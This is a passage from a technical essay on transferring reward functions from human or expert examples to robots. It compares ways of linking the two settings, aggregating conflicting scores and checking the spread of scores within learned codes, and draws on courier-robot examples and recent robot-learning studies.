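Taking a parcel from the drawer might count as a handover, a parcel on the mat as placed, and a parcel in the hedge as dropped. The firm can then pull the goal back, which gives the robot scores R(f(t)) of 10, 6, 6 and 2. The firm needs no aggregation rule, even though two of the robot's situations map to the same example.

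With a *map from example to target*, g, the firm works out which of the robot's situations each human delivery would correspond to:

score ← human delivery → robot's situation

The human courier works only by day, and the robot's camera shows where a parcel is but not how it got there. A handover maps to the customer taking the parcel, while placing and dropping both map to the mat by day. The firm now has to push the goal forward, so it needs an aggregation rule to combine their scores of 6 and 2. No human delivery maps to the mat by night or to the hedge, so these situations get no score.

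With *shared codes*, an encoder a gives each human delivery a code, and an encoder b gives each of the robot's situations a code from the same list:

human delivery → code ← robot's situation

Suppose the code records only whether the parcel is with the customer, on the mat or elsewhere. The firm pushes R forward to the codes, where it has to combine 6 and 2 into one score for "on the mat". It then pulls the result back to the robot, which gets that combined score for the mat both by day and by night. No human delivery has the code "elsewhere", so the hedge gets no score.

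With a *table of matched pairs*, the firm lists the situations that correspond, and either member of a pair can appear in other pairs as well:

robot's situation ← matched pair → human delivery → score

Suppose the table matches the customer taking the parcel with a handover, the mat by day with both placing and dropping, and the mat by night with placing only. Giving each pair the score of its human delivery is a pullback. The firm then pushes these scores forward by combining the scores of all the pairs that contain a given robot situation. It has to combine 6 and 2 for the mat by day, while the mat by night gets 6 and the hedge gets no score because it is in no pair.

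The table shows the results when the firm combines scores by a plain average.

| Robot's situation | Map from target to example | Map from example to target | Shared codes | Matched pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer takes the parcel | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| On the mat by day | 6 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| On the mat by night | 6 | none | 4 | 6 |
| In the hedge | 2 | none | none | none |

### Why the map should run from target to example

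Each of these links is a table of pairs. The map f pairs each robot situation t with f(t), the map g pairs each human delivery e with g(e), and the encoders pair t with e whenever they have the same code. A robot situation needs no aggregation rule if all the human deliveries paired with it have the same score.

Suppose the designer wants every goal on E to give each target situation a score without an aggregation rule. Then each t must have exactly one partner, because a t with no partner would have no score, and some goal would score two partners differently. Such a table is a map from T to E, so the map should run from target to example, opposite to the direction in which the goal is transferred.

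This direction also suits the way robots learn, because a practising robot gets into situations that no demonstrator did, and each one needs a score. Yang, Zu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Cross-domain Videos with Video Prediction Model*, use a map from target to example to provide these scores. Their simulated agents learn from videos of experts with a different colour or a thinner body. The example goal is a video prediction model trained on the expert videos. It scores each frame by the log of its probability given up to 16 earlier frames. A second network translates the agent's frames into the expert's setting, for instance by turning a grey body orange or thinning a thick pole. The agent's reward is the score of the translated frames, plus a bonus for exploring.

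The researchers tested this reward on eight tasks with a colour change and three with a thicker body, though their results count 12 tasks in total, with the new reward coming first in nine. Without the translation step, the same kind of prediction model did reasonably well after a colour change but collapsed when the body was thicker. Another method translated the expert's videos into the agent's setting and did poorly. But it also learned its reward adversarially, by training a network to distinguish the agent's behaviour from the expert's. This kind of training is often unstable, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of direction.

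A pullback's accuracy depends on its map. If scores in E change by at most L per unit of distance, a map that misses the right example by a distance d shifts the score by at most L·d, so mistakes can do the most damage where the example goal's score changes fastest. Yang and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they varied the quality of the translation. A mediocre translator was good enough for some locomotion tasks, but even a modest loss of quality made the agent fail completely at balancing a pole, where a slight tilt matters.

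The map can also hide a judgement. The firm decided that a parcel in the hedge counts as dropped on the mat, so the pullback scored it 2, with no sign that the match was poor. The firm didn't need an aggregation rule, but it still had to choose f, just as de Blanc's agent had to fit a map between two corridors.

### Demonstrations without scores

Demonstrations often come without scores. The designer then knows only what the demonstrator did and how often, which is a distribution over E. The designer can push a distribution forward along a map from example to target without an aggregation rule.

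*Ego4WAM* (2026) uses such a map to train robots on videos of human hands. It reduces each hand to a simple gripper. The gripper's position is the midpoint between the tips of the thumb and index finger, its opening is the distance between those tips, and a few more numbers give its orientation. Two grips that differ only in the other three fingers can therefore become the same gripper pose. This causes no conflict, because the robot uses the videos to learn which movements to imitate. If one grip occurs in 30 frames and the other in 10, the shared pose occurs in 40.

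However, a frequency is a poor substitute for a score. If the human courier places 90 parcels on the mat by day and drops 10, the mat by day has a count of 100, even though customers disliked the drops. The mat by night has a count of 0 only because the courier worked by day. A robot that treated these counts as its goal would needlessly avoid leaving parcels on the mat at night.

### When examples are simpler, richer or in conflict

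A map from target to example is easiest to find when the examples are simpler than the target, because the map can then discard detail. *Knowledge Reutilization in Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) is designed for this case. Its agent learns about tasks with a simplified body and reuses the knowledge with more complex bodies. Success in these tasks, such as reaching a place or moving at a set speed, means the same thing for every body. The method does not cover tasks that depend on how a particular body handles objects.

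Human hands are a harder case because the examples are often richer than the target. *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026) reports that a human hand has about 27 degrees of freedom, while robot hands have 6 to 24 that they can actively control, and that the contact points on the two don't correspond. The natural map therefore runs from the human hand to the robot, as in *Ego4WAM*. A designer who wants to transfer scores can choose one representative human grip for each gripper pose. This gives a map from target to example, but choosing the representative is itself a form of aggregation. Alternatively, the designer can simplify the example goal until it depends only on something both bodies can affect, such as where a cup ends up.

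*DexDuet* (2026), which teaches two-handed robots from human demonstrations, matches parts of hands instead of whole situations. Its reward encourages each region of the robot's hand to touch the object where the corresponding region of the human hand does, and it penalises contacts that the human doesn't make. If the robot has fewer fingers than a person, the reward uses only the fingers that have a match. The method thus compares matched pairs first and aggregates the results at the end. One part of the reward, which compares how the palm and fingers are oriented and how far they open around the object, averages over the two hands, so a good left hand can make up for a bad right one. For opening a jar, where either hand can ruin the attempt, taking the lower of the two hands' scores might be better.

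Examples can also conflict. If two customers give the same placed parcel a 6 and a 9, the firm needs an aggregation rule before it has a goal on E. If the firm has records from two towns, with a map to each, the robot's situation t gets one score from each town, R₁(f₁(t)) and R₂(f₂(t)). A parcel on the mat might score 6 in a quiet town and 1 in a town where parcels are often stolen. Each pullback requires no choices, but the firm still has to choose how to combine the two scores.

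Methods that learn from several experts have to settle this. In *Maximizing Alignment with Minimal Feedback*, Tian, Wu and colleagues (2024) give a simulated robot ten expert videos and compare each attempt with the closest one, which amounts to taking the maximum similarity. In *ConTraIRL*, Gui, Doshi and Banerjee (2026) average the codes of expert states. They reward the agent for the dot product of its own code with this average, a number that is larger when the two codes point in similar directions. The dot product with an average equals the average of the dot products, so the agent maximises its average similarity to the experts.

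Averaging the dot products can lead to very different behaviour from taking their maximum. Suppose one expert steers left around a post and another steers right, and their codes are vectors of length 1 at an angle of 120°. A state with a code halfway between them has a dot product of 0.5 with each, so its average is 0.5. Copying either expert gives an average of (1 − 0.5)/2 = 0.25. If the halfway code corresponds to driving straight ahead, the agent gets the highest average by hitting the post. With the maximum, copying an expert scores 1 and hitting the post scores 0.5. The maximum suits a robot that may follow either expert. Gui and colleagues reduce the problem by training their encoders to give similar codes to expert states that share the same goal and stage of the task.

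Even a goal pulled back from one consistent set of examples may be too crude. *The Embodiment Gap in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) explains that describing how an object should move makes it easier to relate different robots. But even if the desired motion is the same, a robot with a different gripper may let the object slip or be unable to press hard enough. A goal pulled back from the object's motion gives a secure grip and a precarious one the same score until the object falls.

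The courier robot has a similar problem. If its drawer closes on the customer's fingers, the delivery still counts as a handover and scores 10, because no human courier has a drawer. The firm can correct this by adding a term C(t), defined directly on the robot's situations, making the goal R(f(t)) + C(t). Reversing the map wouldn't help, since the human records contain no information about drawers.

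### Encoders and reward heads

Many designers learn the link by training an encoder network, often the same one for both settings, that turns images into codes. The link then consists of shared codes. They then use the examples to train a *reward head*, a function h that turns a code into a score. The robot's reward in situation t is h(b(t)).

Applying h to the robot's codes is a pullback along b and requires no choice. Training h pushes the example goal forward along a, which does require a choice unless the example goal is constant on each code (the factoring condition again). If it is not constant, a head that minimises squared error gives each code the average score of the training examples with that code, weighted by how often they occur. If the courier's records contain equal numbers of placed and dropped parcels, "on the mat" scores 4. If they contain nine placed parcels for every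 dropped one, it scores 5.6. The robot then gets 5.6 even when it drops a parcel, because the human courier rarely dropped one.

Real encoders usually produce codes that are lists of continuous numbers, so two examples hardly ever have the same code. The head then averages over nearby codes, and how widely it averages depends on how smooth its learned function is. It also outputs a number for every code, including codes far from any example, where pushing the goal forward would give no score.

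Some designs have no reward head. One approach in *Representation Alignment from Human Feedback for Cross-Embodiment Reward Learning from Mixed-Quality Demonstrations* (2024) scores a situation by the distance between its code and the code of a goal. This defines the goal directly on the codes, so the robot's score is a plain pullback. The designer must still choose the goal code and the distance measure.

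Other methods train the encoder so that a second network can't predict which setting a code came from. This can force the encoder to give the same code to situations that it should keep apart. Suppose the human courier drops 10% of parcels and the robot drops 40%, and the codes of the human deliveries separate dropped parcels from placed ones. If the codes must have the same distribution in both settings, only 10% of the robot's deliveries can have a "dropped" code. At least 30% of its deliveries are then dropped parcels with the code of a placed one, and the reward head scores them as placed.

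### Measuring the spread within codes

Aggregation matters only where examples with the same code have different scores, and a designer can measure how much they differ. A *spread check* could work as follows:

1. Set aside some scored examples that the encoder and the head have not trained on.
2. Group these examples by code. If the codes are continuous, group each example with its nearest neighbours.
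3. Measure the spread of the scores in each group, for instance by the range or the variance.
4. Compute the codes of situations that the robot itself gets into, and count how many have no scored example nearby.
5. Have people score some examples twice, to estimate how much of the spread is noise.

For the courier, the range is 0 for "with the customer" and 4 for "on the mat". An encoder that also recorded how the parcel landed would reduce the second range to 0. The average variance within codes is also the smallest mean squared error that any reward head can achieve with that encoder, so a larger or better-trained head can't make up for a large spread. The check needs new examples because an encoder can give every training example its own code, and the training data would then show no spread.

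An early experiment illustrates why the fourth step is needed. In *Cross-Domain Perceptual Reward Functions*, Edwards, Sood and Isbell (2017) wanted to direct an agent to a coloured room in a maze with a picture of a sign-language handshape or a recording of a spoken command. In a second task, the agent had to play a tune on a piano from a guitar recording or sheet music. They used a table of matched goal pairs to train two encoders to produce shared codes, so that the dot product of two codes would be higher for a matching pair than for a mismatched one. The agent received this dot product as its reward.

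On 5,000 new pairs, the reward was highest for the correct goal 98% of the time for handshapes, 98.6% for speech, 90.4% for guitar and 88.8% for sheet music. Chance would have given 34.2% in the maze and 0.2% for music. Agents trained with the speech reward learned to reach and stay in the right room in both test mazes, but those trained with the handshape reward did so in only one. Edwards and colleagues suggest this was because the handshape reward also gave intermediate scores to hallways. The matched pairs contained only goals, so neither training nor the accuracy test had covered hallways.

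Positive scores in a hallway can keep an agent there. Suppose a hallway cell gives 0.5 per step, the right room gives 1 per step, and the cells between them give nothing. With a discount factor of 0.9, standing still in the hallway is worth 5. Leaving for the right room, eight steps away, is worth 0.5 + 0.9⁸ × 10 = 4.8.

### Experiments with shared codes

Gui and colleagues provide some of the clearest evidence that merging too much can ruin a transferred goal. In their simulations, the dynamics (such as friction) and the goal (such as a target speed) vary separately. Experts demonstrate some combinations, and the agent must then handle a new combination whose dynamics and goal it has met only separately. The method uses two encoders. One gives similar codes to states with the same dynamics, the other to states with the same goal, and the reward is the sum of the two dot products. They also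 tried a single encoder for both. A score of 1 equals the expert's return.

| Simulated body | One encoder | Two encoders |
|---|---|---|
| Ant | 0.27 | 0.93 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.59 | 0.95 |
| Walker | 0.58 | 0.96 |

An earlier method with a single shared code scored between 0.50 and 0.57 on new combinations, but between 0.96 and 0.98 when only the dynamics changed. This fits the factoring condition, since merging different dynamics does little harm if they share the same goal.

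The agent also needed some examples from the target setting. In the results above, it had a fifth of the states from one expert run in the new combination. For HalfCheetah, the score fell from 0.95 to 0.53 with a tenth of the states, to 0.27 with a twentieth, and to 0.04 with none. The three rival methods scored at most 0.06 with none. We can use scored examples from E to check whether the encoder a merges too much, but we need situations from T to check whether b gives them the right codes.

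Merging is useful when it removes a difference that doesn't matter. *Context Matters* (Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu, 2025) trains reward features that depend on context. A robot arm should keep its distance from a hot stove, but if the stove is off, the feature should have the same value at two steps away as at ten. To teach this, people compare two situations and say in which one the robot better respects a particular feature. They can also answer that the two are equivalent, which directly identifies situations that the encoder may merge. The features then serve as shared codes. The reward for a new task is a weighted sum of them, so the method transfers between contexts and preferences instead of between bodies.

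In tests with simulated users on three tabletop tasks, the method learned a new reward from a tenth as many comparisons as methods that learn a general representation from many tasks. With five to ten comparisons, its rewards were up to 15% more accurate. All the methods had first used the same number of questions, 100 or 300, to train their representations. The learned features sometimes merged too much. For example, when a cup was full, the feature for distance from a laptop was low at most positions, including some where it should have been higher.

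In a study with 12 participants, people's contexts differed too. Participants rated the trained features as closer to their preferences than the original ones. But six wanted roughly the same relationship between a utensil's sharpness and the robot's distance from a person, while the other six described five variations of it. An encoder trained on one person's answers could therefore merge situations that another person would score differently.

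Transfer between bodies is a harder test. Tian and colleagues trained an encoder on videos of a Franka robot arm pushing objects together. The videos came in 150 sets of three, ranked by a simulated person. To compute a reward, they match frames of the robot's video with frames of an expert video, using weights that make the total mismatch small, and score each frame by its weighted mismatch. The method therefore combines shared codes with a weighted table of matched pairs.

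The rank correlation between the learned reward and the true one was 0.59 for the Franka arm, and 0.47 when the researchers applied the same encoder to a Kuka arm. For a reward model fitted directly to the rankings, the figures were 0.38 and 0.31. Both methods lost about a fifth of their correlation on the Kuka arm, so the new method's advantage seems to come from learning a better reward rather than from transferring noticeably better.

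Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) use a single encoder for many bodies in *Robometer*. They trained a vision-language model on more than a million recordings from 21 kinds of robot, along with videos of people, to predict how far a task has progressed on a scale from 0 to 1. In a successful recording with T frames, the target for frame t is t/T, so the examples can conflict. If a gripper touches a cup in the second of eight frames, the target at that moment is 0.25, but if a slower gripper touches it in the fourth, the target is 0.5.

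The reward head gives a probability to each of ten levels of progress, and the reward is the mean of this distribution. If half the probability is on 0.1 and half on 0.9, the reward is 0.5, the same as if the model were certain that the task was half done. The reward therefore discards the distribution's width, which could serve as a quick spread check, though an unreliable one if the model is overconfident.

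The researchers tested the model on 976 new recordings of six bodies, three of which were not in the training data. They measured the correlation between predicted progress and time in successful recordings, and used Kendall's τ, which runs from −1 to 1, to measure how well the reward ranks failed, partly successful and successful attempts.

| Training | Correlation with time | Ranking of attempts |
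|---|---|---|
| Progress in successful attempts | 0.93 | 0.31 |
| Adding comparisons between recordings | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Adding failed attempts | 0.94 | 0.64 |

A designer who tested the first version only on successful attempts would have found almost nothing wrong with it, so the examples for a spread check should include failures. The full model's rewards also helped an SO-101 arm, which was not in the training data, to learn. The arm succeeded 2.4 times as often, on average, as it did with the best alternative for each task.

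Good average results can hide failures with particular robot bodies. *RoboReward* (2026) tested 22 vision-language models that watch a robot and rate its progress from 1 to 5. The best model had a mean error of 0.665 points, but that model was not the best in every setting. Accuracy varied widely between bodies, scenes and camera angles, so it makes sense to run the spread check separately for each body.

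### Differences that never occur in the examples

A spread check can't detect that something matters if it is the same in every example. In Armstrong's *Goal completion*, a rocket has to carry a passenger to a space station and stop there. Each turn, it can change its speed by up to 3. The agent has recordings of expert human flights and knows that each turn carries a penalty of 1. It doesn't know that a change of 2 is uncomfortable, with a penalty of 10, or that a change of 3 kills the passenger, with a penalty of 1,000.

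The experts never change speed by more than 1. The passenger survives all their flights, and a pair of dice in the windscreen always stays attached. The passenger's survival matters enormously, unlike the dice, but neither outcome ever varies, so the scores of these flights can't show which one matters. The discomfort is even harder to find because no variable in the rocket's state records it.

The agent can still notice that its goal is missing something. In a follow-up post, also part of *Goal completion*, the rocket starts 36 squares from the station and the experts take 12 turns to get there. If only the number of turns mattered, the best flight would take nine turns and use speed changes of 2, so the experts' flight is not the best one under the goal the agent knows. Armstrong proposes that the agent look for a simple feature that separates the two flights, such as the size of the speed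 changes, and ask people whether it matters. Alongside the spread check, designers could similarly test whether the transferred goal ranks expert behaviour at or near the top.

Finding the right features doesn't always determine their weights. The experts never use changes of 2 or 3, so their flights don't show how the two should be weighted relative to each other. Armstrong suggests adding extreme examples, such as a flight carrying urgently needed medical supplies, on which an expert might accept some discomfort but not a death.

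Some unexplained behaviour has no deeper reason. A commenter on the first post imagines pilots who spend ten turns on a paper checklist before setting off, and an agent that learns to sit still for ten turns as well. *Aligning Robot Representations with Humans*, by Bobu and Peng, describes the same difficulty for robots. When a person's input doesn't fit a robot's representation, it is hard to tell whether the representation lacks something or the person made a mistake. A large spread within a code has the same two explanations. Scoring examples twice helps separate them, because random mistakes change between scorings, while a missing distinction produces the same difference each time.

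Bobu and Peng also warn of the opposite error. A very flexible representation can explain almost any single piece of input, even if it lacks the feature the person had in mind. They expect such gaps to show up only when people give input so varied that no single explanation fits all of it.
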